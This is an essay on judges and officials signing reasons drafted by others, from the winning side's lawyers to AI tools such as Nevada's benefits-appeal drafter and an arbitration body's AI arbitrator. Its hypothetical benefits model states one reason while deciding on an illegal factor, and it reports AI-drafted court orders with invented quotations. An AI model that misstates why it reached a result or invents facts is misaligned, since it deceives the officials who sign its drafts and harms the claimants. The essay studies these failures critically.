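An appeals court thought findings prepared in this way needed especially close review, and it reversed the decision. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court restored Anderson's victory. The justices criticized judges who copy findings written by the winning side, because a lawyer who already knows the result may exaggerate. But they held that even findings copied word for word "are those of the court", so an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. They also saw no reason to doubt that these findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions".

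A judge's signature is enough to make findings "those of the court", but they are the judge's considered conclusions only if the judge has also thought about them and agreed. The justices did not have to say what happens when a judge signs without thinking, because this judge had supplied the main reasons himself and heard the city's objections.

LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on judicial copying, includes *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), in which a Maine trial judge asked only the winning side for findings and gave its lawyer no indication of why it had won. The evidence was long and conflicting. Maine's highest court held that the lawyer could not have guessed the judge's rationale, and it sent the case back. The lawyer was in the position of the court clerk Babic and Cohen imagine, who has to find a respectable reason for someone else's decision.

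Reading and editing a draft may not be enough either. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), a judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its typing errors and its references to numbered "Facts" that appeared nowhere in the decision. The judge had also made some 94 changes, so the appeals court was certain that the judge had read the brief, but it still considered the findings inadequate.

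American appeals courts are stricter about judges adopting a party's text as a full opinion than as findings of fact. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), one court refused to accept an opinion that was essentially the winner's proposed text, because an opinion should prove to the parties that the judge "actively wrestled with their claims". Another court objected in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990) that a judge who adopts a whole brief hides which arguments were persuasive. The loser cannot tell, because a good brief contains every argument that might work.

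### A judgment copied from one party

Eric Cojocaru suffered permanent brain damage when his mother's uterus ruptured before his birth in a Vancouver hospital. After a 30-day trial, Justice Groves found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable and awarded $4 million. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), Groves copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the family's closing submissions, without attribution, and wrote 40 in his own words.

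The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that Groves had reached his own conclusions. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. It treated the copying as a question of fair process rather than of whether the reasons were adequate, and it presumed that the judge had acted with integrity. A party can rebut that presumption by showing that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would think the judge had not personally considered the evidence and arguments, or had not been independent and impartial. The presumption stood in this case because Groves had rejected some of the family's submissions, stated his final conclusions in his own words and awarded a different amount of damages from the one they asked for.

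The Court then examined the reasons themselves and held only one of the five defendants liable, Dr. Yue, who had not made the risk of a rupture clear enough before the mother agreed to a vaginal birth. Groves had blamed the nurse for reacting too slowly, but the evidence showed that nobody could have delivered the boy in time to prevent the damage. Groves had also misunderstood the evidence against another doctor.

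Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) defended copying as necessary for an efficient legal system, and much of it is harmless. But these mistakes are what one would expect from a judge who accepted one side's account too readily. They don't prove that he did, since judges who write every word themselves also misread evidence. And even if he made the reasons his own, they may not justify the result, because a judge can adopt bad reasons.

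### What adoption requires

Adoption means taking responsibility for reasons that someone or something else drafted, after judging them for oneself. The copying cases suggest what a judge has to do:

- She must know the evidence and the parties' arguments from somewhere other than the draft. Otherwise she cannot tell what it leaves out.
- She must decide for herself that the reasons are good enough, with the time and freedom to reject them.
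- She must answer for them afterward, by correcting them if they prove wrong and applying them to the next similar case.

The legal tests are easier to satisfy, because courts presume that a judge did her job and rarely let anyone ask her whether she did. A judgment can therefore survive an appeal even if she never adopted its reasons. A judge who thought hard about a draft and agreed with every word could also have her judgment overturned if she left no trace of having done so.

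A judge who adopts reasons someone else wrote can sincerely claim that they are sufficient to justify the result. If the judge in *Clifford* had studied the winning lawyer's findings and agreed with them, he could honestly have said that they justified his decision, but not that they were why he made it, because he decided before he saw them. In Anderson's case the judge could honestly say both, assuming that his memorandum gave his real reasons.

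A reason that misstates why a machine made a recommendation can therefore become a person's actual reason for a decision. Suppose the benefits office's model recommends dismissing Dora Lane's appeal because she has appealed before, but its stated reason is her late report. An official called a referee reads her file, checks the dates and concludes that the late report defeats the appeal. If he would have refused to sign without a sound legal ground, the decision depends on the late report, whatever produced the recommendation.

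This works less well in close cases. Suppose a referee reviews 100 appeals from people who have appealed before. In 70 the law is clear, and he corrects the model whenever it is wrong. In the other 30, whether the claimant had "good cause" is arguable, and he would sign a competent draft for either side. The model recommends dismissal in 20 of those 30, but would have recommended it in only 12 of them if the files had listed no earlier appeals. Eight people lose because of their earlier appeals, which is an illegal factor, although the referee read every file and believed every reason he signed. He could prevent this by writing down his own decision before seeing the model's, but he would lose much of the time the model saves.

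### Signing a machine's draft

Nevada planned to have a computer system draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, describes how the system, built on a Google cloud service, would analyze the hearing transcript and documents and recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. A referee would then sign or revise the recommendation. The state's employment department expected to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

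If the five minutes includes the referee's review, it is too short for a referee who did not attend the hearing. People speak about 150 words a minute, so an hour's hearing produces about 9,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a referee could read about 1,250 of them in five minutes. A referee who conducted the hearing already knows the evidence and might only need to check the draft against it.

The plan also makes signing easier than disagreeing. If a referee revises the draft, the department investigates the discrepancy, but as Pasquale describes the plan, signing a bad draft would not trigger an investigation. Experts quoted in press coverage warned that a court reviewing the ruling could not substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the system invented a fact and the referee missed it, the claimant might have no later chance to correct it.

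In 2025, staff of two U.S. federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, used generative AI to prepare orders that misquoted state law, named people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. The judges withdrew the orders and told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern and a law clerk had used the software and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Both judges had to answer for text they had not adopted. A judge can therefore be answerable for reasons without having judged them, and an institution that can always name a responsible person may still have nobody who thought about the case.

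Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, gives several examples of judges who have disclosed their use of AI. In 2023 a Colombian judge asked ChatGPT legal questions while deciding whether an autistic child was entitled to healthcare benefits, and an Indian judge asked it to summarize the case law on bail. In 2024 an American appeals judge asked it what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. Hendrickx also cites a UNESCO survey in which 6 to 9 percent of judges, across more than 90 countries, reported using a chatbot for work daily or weekly.

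Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal used ChatGPT to write a paragraph summarizing an area of law. He adopted it as his own, telling a lawyers' conference in 2023 that he already knew the answer, could recognize the paragraph as acceptable and took full responsibility for it. A Dutch court took a greater risk in 2024 when it asked ChatGPT factual questions to help it calculate damages. A judge who knows the law can check a legal summary by reading it, but to check a figure she needs a source outside the draft, and the parties need a chance to dispute it.

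Disclosure lets the parties know what to check, but it does not show that the judge checked anything. Under the EU's AI Act, adopting a text can in effect replace disclosure. The Act requires people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to label it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A judge who signs a machine's draft could probably claim this exception, although it is unclear how careful the review has to be.

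### Can anyone else consider the case?

Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues that officials cannot delegate their duty to consider a case. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. Aboriginal women who opposed the bridge had put some of their reasons in confidential documents, because their tradition forbade men to know those reasons. The minister, Robert Tickner, relied on someone else's account of the documents instead of reading them himself. He may have meant this as a courtesy, but a statute required him to consider what the women had submitted, and the court held that he had not.

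Justice Burchett wrote that the minister could have help finding out what the documents contained but had to "apply his own mind" to them and could not rely on someone else's assessment of their worth. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view" of the submissions, and that the minister must also appreciate who is making them.

Pasquale uses this to reject the comparison between an AI system and a law clerk. He thinks a clerk has some experience of the world the case is about, whereas a language model only predicts text. He also thinks the comparison is irrelevant, because the decision-maker must engage with the case personally no matter who helps.

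Only the duty of personal engagement supports his conclusion. If a referee judges a draft for herself, it matters little whether the drafter has experienced losing a job. The lawyer who wrote the findings in Anderson was a paid partisan, which is arguably worse than lacking that experience. But if the referee does not judge the draft, an experienced clerk cannot do it for her.

*Tickner* would also allow a referee to use software. A program could transcribe a hearing, find the relevant pages or list each side's arguments, as long as the referee then looked at the important material herself. A program that writes a recommendation with reasons goes further, because it has already assessed what the evidence is worth. The referee may read that assessment but may not simply accept it.

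Courts can sometimes tell from how little time an official had that he did not properly consider a case. In *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian court found that an immigration minister had not properly considered two cases when he had at most 43 minutes for more than 700 pages. Pasquale thinks it would be too controlling to make a minister read every page, but he thinks the minister should consider the core arguments himself. If there are too many cases for that, Pasquale suggests appointing more ministers or letting parliament give the job to more people.

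The argument does not apply everywhere. *Tickner* interpreted a statute that gave the decision to one particular minister. American courts usually ask whether an agency explained its decision adequately, not whether an official thought about it. Pasquale also accepts automation in simple, low-stakes cases, such as a ticket for running a red light caught on video, provided a person is available to hear an appeal.

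### A defense of rubber stamps

The law professor Adam Samaha defends some rubber-stamping by officials. In an abstract reproduced in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he defines it as following another actor's views "without serious second thought" and calls it disreputable but extremely common in government. Pasquale quotes him explaining that rubber-stamping can be a way to get good decisions without using too many resources, or a second-best response to legal constraints and too much work.

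An invented example shows how this could be right. Suppose a model recommends the correct result in 950 of 1,000 appeals. A hurried referee overrides 60 recommendations, correcting 20 errors and introducing 40. The office then decides 930 appeals correctly, 20 fewer than if she had signed every recommendation.

That is a good argument for letting the model decide, but not for having the referee sign. Her signature implies that someone considered the appeal. If nobody did, the office should say so and publish the model's error rate. Claimants could then object to the arrangement, which they cannot do while they believe a referee read their files.

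Samaha briefly considers "thoughtfulness audits" to catch officials who do not think. The office could mix 50 drafts that reach the wrong result into a referee's ordinary work and stop them before they reached a claimant. If she signed 35 of them, her signature would be poor evidence that she had adopted what she signed. Samaha notes that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, that audits cost money, and that the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. Planted drafts would make rubber-stamping easier to verify, but they would not solve the other problems. An office that bought the software to save time has little reason to pay for evidence that its referees are hurrying.

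### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, offers what it calls an AI arbitrator. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide without live witnesses. According to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with experts' help. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the tool is optional and has its own rules.

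The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator extracts the issues, summarizes the case and drafts an award, as Gorer (2026) explains in *AI Arbitration*. According to the association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*, the parties first confirm that the system has interpreted their submissions correctly, and a human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning and the draft, revises them where necessary and signs the award.

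The AAA's AI arbitrator had little track record in the first half of 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), published in May, reported that the system had not issued its first award as of March and that the association expected to extend it to other kinds of cases later in the year. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that lawyers were interested but many did not want to go first.

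In theory, this arrangement makes adoption easier than Nevada's does. The reviewing arbitrator can read the same documents as the system, and there is no live testimony whose tone a transcript would lose. The parties also confirm the summary before anyone decides the case, which catches some misunderstandings and is a step few human judges offer. But their confirmation shows only that the summary is accurate. The arbitrator must still read enough of the documents to judge the draft, and a low price for the service would leave little time for that.

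In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) added a Resolution Simulator, which it presents as a way for one party to see how an arbitrator might resolve its dispute. The simulator uses the same reasoning system to produce a simulated decision. That decision binds no one, so nobody has to adopt its reasons.

### What an institution could vouch for

If the association dropped the human arbitrator and issued the system's awards in its own name, or the benefits office did the same with its letters, the institution could still state reasons and take responsibility for them. But a court believes a reason only if enough of its judges do, and here no person would have considered the particular case.

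The institution might still be able to vouch for some reasons. For Lane's letter, the benefits office would have to know four things:

- The fourteen-day rule is valid, and the office applies it to everyone.
- The record of when she reported her move is reliable, and she has had a chance to correct it.
- The system rarely misapplies the rule to files like hers.
- The system's verdict in such files depends on the rule, not on something like her earlier appeals.

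Officials can decide in advance whether the rule is valid and test how the system applies it. They could then honestly write that a report on day thirty defeats the appeal, much as a city can defend a red-light camera ticket that nobody reviewed. The city has judged the rule and tested the camera. It knows that a few tickets are wrong, so it must give drivers an easy way to contest them.

The office could not vouch for a judgment that no official had made. Suppose Lane reported her move on the tenth day but gave the wrong apartment number, so the letter about her examination still did not reach her. Whether this is "good cause" depends on how careful a claimant has to be, and officials may never have considered such a mistake. If the model writes that her carelessness rules out good cause, that statement would not reflect any view the office held. A 98 percent success rate in earlier cases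 would show that the system usually agrees with tribunals, but not that anyone at the office thinks this reason is good enough.

Arbitration differs because the parties can agree to the procedure. Two construction companies that knowingly choose a machine to settle a bill have much less reason to complain than Lane, who cannot take her claim to another benefits office. But courts enforce arbitration awards and seldom correct their legal errors, so even a company that agreed to the arrangement in a standard contract might have to pay for a mistake that no person ever examined.

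### Substitutes for a sincere author

If nobody adopts the reasons, other safeguards might do some of the work that sincerity does when a judge writes her own opinion.

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for people to follow directly. If the benefits office used a published formula, Lane could see that it counted earlier appeals and could predict the result of her next appeal. The office would also find it hard to keep such a factor in a formula that everyone could read. But describing a formula accurately does not justify it, so someone must still defend the factors and their weights.

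Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, review the drawbacks of requiring interpretable models. Simple models are sometimes less accurate and may take more work to build. A strict requirement could rule out language models altogether, since they depend on very large networks. That would be a serious loss for an office that has to read letters and medical reports, though it could use a formula for the deadline and leave the reports to a person.

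In a *faithfulness audit*, someone independent of the office would repeat the officials' test on the 200 files. The auditor could discover that people were losing benefits because they had appealed before, and make the office fix the model. Good results would also give the public evidence for trusting it. But the audit would only produce a rate across the files, so it wouldn't settle what happened in Lane's case, and it wouldn't tell her what rule will govern her next appeal.

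The office could also *bind the system to its stated reasons*. In Lane's case, the office could then defend the dismissal only on the ground in her letter. If she proved that she had reported her move on the tenth day, it could not rerun the model and rule against her because of her earlier appeals. It would have to reconsider the rest of her claim without regard to those appeals. *Chenery* binds American agencies in a similar way, but only until the case returns to them.

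The office would have to apply the same reason in other people's cases or explain the difference. Suppose a search finds 40 claimants who reported late and blamed a misdirected letter. Twenty-five lost and 15 won, and none of the winners had appealed before. The office would have to find a lawful difference between the two groups or correct one set of decisions. Comparing the cases reveals the hidden factor without anyone inspecting the model, and once the office treats all 40 claimants alike, that factor no longer affects their outcomes.

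Binding the office to its reasons works only if the reasons are specific. A letter that said only that "the evidence as a whole does not establish good cause" would commit the office to nothing. If the stated rule is wrong, the office must be able to abandon it openly, or it would have to repeat the mistake with every later claimant.

A *right to an explanation* lets the person who lost demand more information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. Metikoš and van Domselaar quote the conclusion of the EU's Court of Justice that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a decision works, mainly so that they can contest it. The Court held that the explanation must be intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough, but it might be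 enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to the test that revealed the effect of Lane's earlier appeals.

This right comes from the EU's data protection law and covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a human signature can put a decision outside it. The Court narrowed that gap in 2023, when it treated a credit score as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But a referee who signs nearly everything could still claim to have decided each case. Lane would then have no right to know how the machine reached its result, even though no person had judged her appeal.

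Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover decisions that a person makes with a machine's help, and it entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), those duties now begin on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date covers systems used in courts, so litigants may have to wait until then to rely on Article 86 with any confidence.

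Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that neither law settles whether an explanation must be faithful or need only be plausible. ADELE, a pilot system for predicting cases in Italy and Bulgaria, gives judges a general account of how it works but cannot explain a particular prediction. Brazil's INACIA, which uses a language model to assess cases, gives specific reasons, but those may be untrue. If Lane used her right and received another letter about her late report, she would be no better off.

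The table shows how well each substitute serves the functions sincerity is supposed to serve, assuming the office carries out the substitute in good faith.

| | Scrutiny | Respect | Restraint | Guidance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable model** | Good | Partial | Good | Good | Partial |
| **Faithfulness audit** | Partial | Poor | Partial | Poor | Good |
| **Binding to stated reasons** | Good | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial |
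| **Right to an explanation** | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial |

None of them does well on respect, because that requires a reason that somebody believes justifies using force. When the reason is a deadline, officials can supply that belief in advance by approving the rule. Binding the system to the rule would then protect Lane better than a hurried signature would. When the reason is the wrong apartment number, a referee would have to read what she wrote and decide whether she should lose the payments because of her mistake.
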